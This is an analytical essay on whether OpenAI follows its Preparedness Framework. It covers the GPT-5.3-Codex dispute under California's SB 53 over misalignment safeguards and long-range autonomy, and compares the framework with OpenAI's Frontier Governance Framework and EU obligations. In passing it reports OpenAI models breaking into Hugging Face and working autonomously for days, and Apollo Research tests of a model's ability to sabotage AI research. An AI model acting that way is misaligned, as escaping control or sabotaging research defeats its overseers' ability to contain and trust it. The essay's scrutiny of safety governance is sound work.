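Of the five criticisms, only Steven Adler's is about a particular rule in the framework. In April 2025 he said that OpenAI was quietly reducing its commitments. He was largely right, since OpenAI had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models without listing this in the change log. OpenAI publicly responded to such complaints by saying that automation had made its testing more efficient, which doesn't address fine-tuning.

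The other four mainly said that OpenAI gave safety too little money, attention or time. All four left before OpenAI rated any model High, so their accounts can't show how the company behaves when the framework's strictest rules apply. But the accounts are relevant to how much to trust its leaders with the discretion the framework gives them.

### Why OpenAI might follow it anyway

Breaking a published rule can hurt a company even if nobody can fine it, because customers, politicians and its own employees can compare what it did with what it wrote. OpenAI increases this potential harm to itself by repeating the promise in public, as when it told policymakers that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

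The thresholds also give staff a shared basis for planning. OpenAI started building its biology safeguards before it had firm evidence that a model needed them, partly because it had written down which capability would require them. An employee who wants more time can point to the threshold instead of persuading colleagues from scratch that the danger is serious. Any employee can also report a possible violation, which OpenAI has promised to investigate.

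The best evidence that the framework matters is from August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical and paused some of the work on it. OpenAI would probably have taken some of these steps anyway, because two of its models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, but the framework gave it a reason to act before Astra had caused any harm. The later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence, since OpenAI referred only to its "safety standards".

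A voluntary rule is most useful when it is clear. If a rule can be read in two ways, the company can choose the less demanding reading without breaking the rule or admitting to changing it. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this in February 2026.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, often called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts. The law doesn't set its own standard for what the framework must achieve, so a company doesn't violate it by making weak promises.

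The first public test came within weeks, with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that version 2 requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The dispute comes down to two neighbouring cells in a table. In the cell that lists the safeguards for a High cyber model, OpenAI wrote:

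> "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment"

The cell next to it describes the risk. Its sentence about models that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring begins:

> "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability"

In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work for long stretches without human direction). It promised to clarify this in a future version. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this.

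The Midas Project read the requirement as unconditional. It argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The complaint's reading fits the text better. The other requirements in the same cell have no unstated conditions, and version 2 suggests elsewhere that a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category should need a report on misalignment, so the cyber requirement would add little if it also depended on autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, because a model that can't act alone for long is much less likely to sabotage the company. The wording leaves some doubt, which Stein-Perlman noticed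 in his review of version 2, so OpenAI could have fixed it long before the release.

The two readings differ mainly in the burden of proof. Version 2 accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one way of showing that a model is safe from misalignment. Under the complaint's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by demonstrating that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't carry out severe harm by itself. Under OpenAI's reading, it didn't need to demonstrate this, and the safeguards would become necessary only once it found that the model had autonomous capability.

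That difference mattered because the evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. It also acknowledged that its internal monitoring, which reviewed activity only afterwards, wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. If the requirement applied, the system card suggests that OpenAI hadn't met it.

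Other results in the card pointed in both directions:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens.
- OpenAI itself thought the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Irregular found that the model couldn't solve any of its most realistic multi-stage scenarios.
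- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it an average best score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo had told the model to carry out the sabotage, and hadn't tested whether it could hide it from realistic monitoring. It found that the model rarely deceived anyone on its own initiative.

Apollo warned that the gain might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. The company had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy. If it had, even its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

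### No public outcome

California's attorney general enforces the Act. The office told Nolan that it couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. There has been no public finding for or against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. California sued the company in November 2026 over its safety culture, but it isn't clear whether that case is related to the complaint.

The Hugging Face break-in revived the argument in July. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking "where are the safeguards now", since the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and had reportedly worked by themselves for days. OpenAI was treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity, so by July the company's own reading of the framework seemed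 to require protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use. OpenAI could still argue that a cybersecurity test isn't "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase that version 2 doesn't define.

Johnston and Calvin also thought the break-in looked like evidence of Critical capability, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. Johnston conceded that the definition left room for dispute, because it requires working exploits "of all severity levels" and the models might not have shown that they could break into the core of an operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. Under version 2, only OpenAI can make the rating that triggers the rules.

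### What the separate legal document changes

In the February dispute both sides argued about the wording of the Preparedness Framework. In May, however, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as "our Frontier AI Framework" under the California Act, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its own policy, which can go beyond what the law requires. The two documents cover much of the same ground but make different promises:

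| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Tier 3: no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Misalignment inside the company | Safeguards for large-scale internal use of a High cyber model | Covers internal use "in some cases", without naming particular safeguards |
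| Changes to the text | No deadline for publishing them | OpenAI must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Regular checks | Review at least once a year | Assessment at least every 12 months, and a plan to fix any breach of the EU code |
| Serious incidents | No rule on telling regulators | Reports to the authorities where the law requires them |

California can most easily enforce the promises in the right-hand column. Some of these are clear, such as the 30-day deadline and the promise to explain in writing why OpenAI considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. If OpenAI released a model without that explanation, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case. It would be much harder to prove that the risk was unacceptable, because OpenAI sets the acceptable level and judges whether the model meets it.

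The legal document omits the strongest promises in the Preparedness Framework, including the halt at Critical. If the Midas Project brought the same complaint about a model released today, it would have to argue that OpenAI had broken a more general promise to keep the risk of losing control of a model at an acceptable level, rather than simply point to the rule on misalignment safeguards.

The legal document refers readers to one part of the Preparedness Framework, the appendix on how OpenAI makes decisions. A court might treat that appendix as part of the legal framework, but this would add little, because the appendix gives the chief executive the final decision and allows the leadership to act without the SAG.

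Keeping the Preparedness Framework outside the law may let OpenAI commit to more in it, because a company that could be fined for breaking any specific promise has a reason to make vague ones. But OpenAI can then also break its commitments with fewer consequences. It hasn't yet published a version that would show which effect is stronger.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage severe risks, and its code of practice calls for them to have a safety and security framework. OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework the "publicly available summary" of its safety and security framework, so European regulators may be able to hold the company to a fuller text that the public can't read. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the code, and the subsidiary's board oversees the risks for EU purposes.

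Other laws may apply regardless of what OpenAI calls its documents. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI and said the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Consumer protection law often covers misleading claims, so a state could in principle use it if OpenAI misled customers about following the Preparedness Framework.

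The California Act also has a gap where the Preparedness Framework is strongest, in the development of models that OpenAI hasn't released. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the break-in hadn't triggered any disclosure rule. In August OpenAI asked the state to close part of this gap by requiring monitoring of leading models for potential serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had begun to require much of this monitoring in its own research that summer, and an amendment would stop it from dropping the practice at will.
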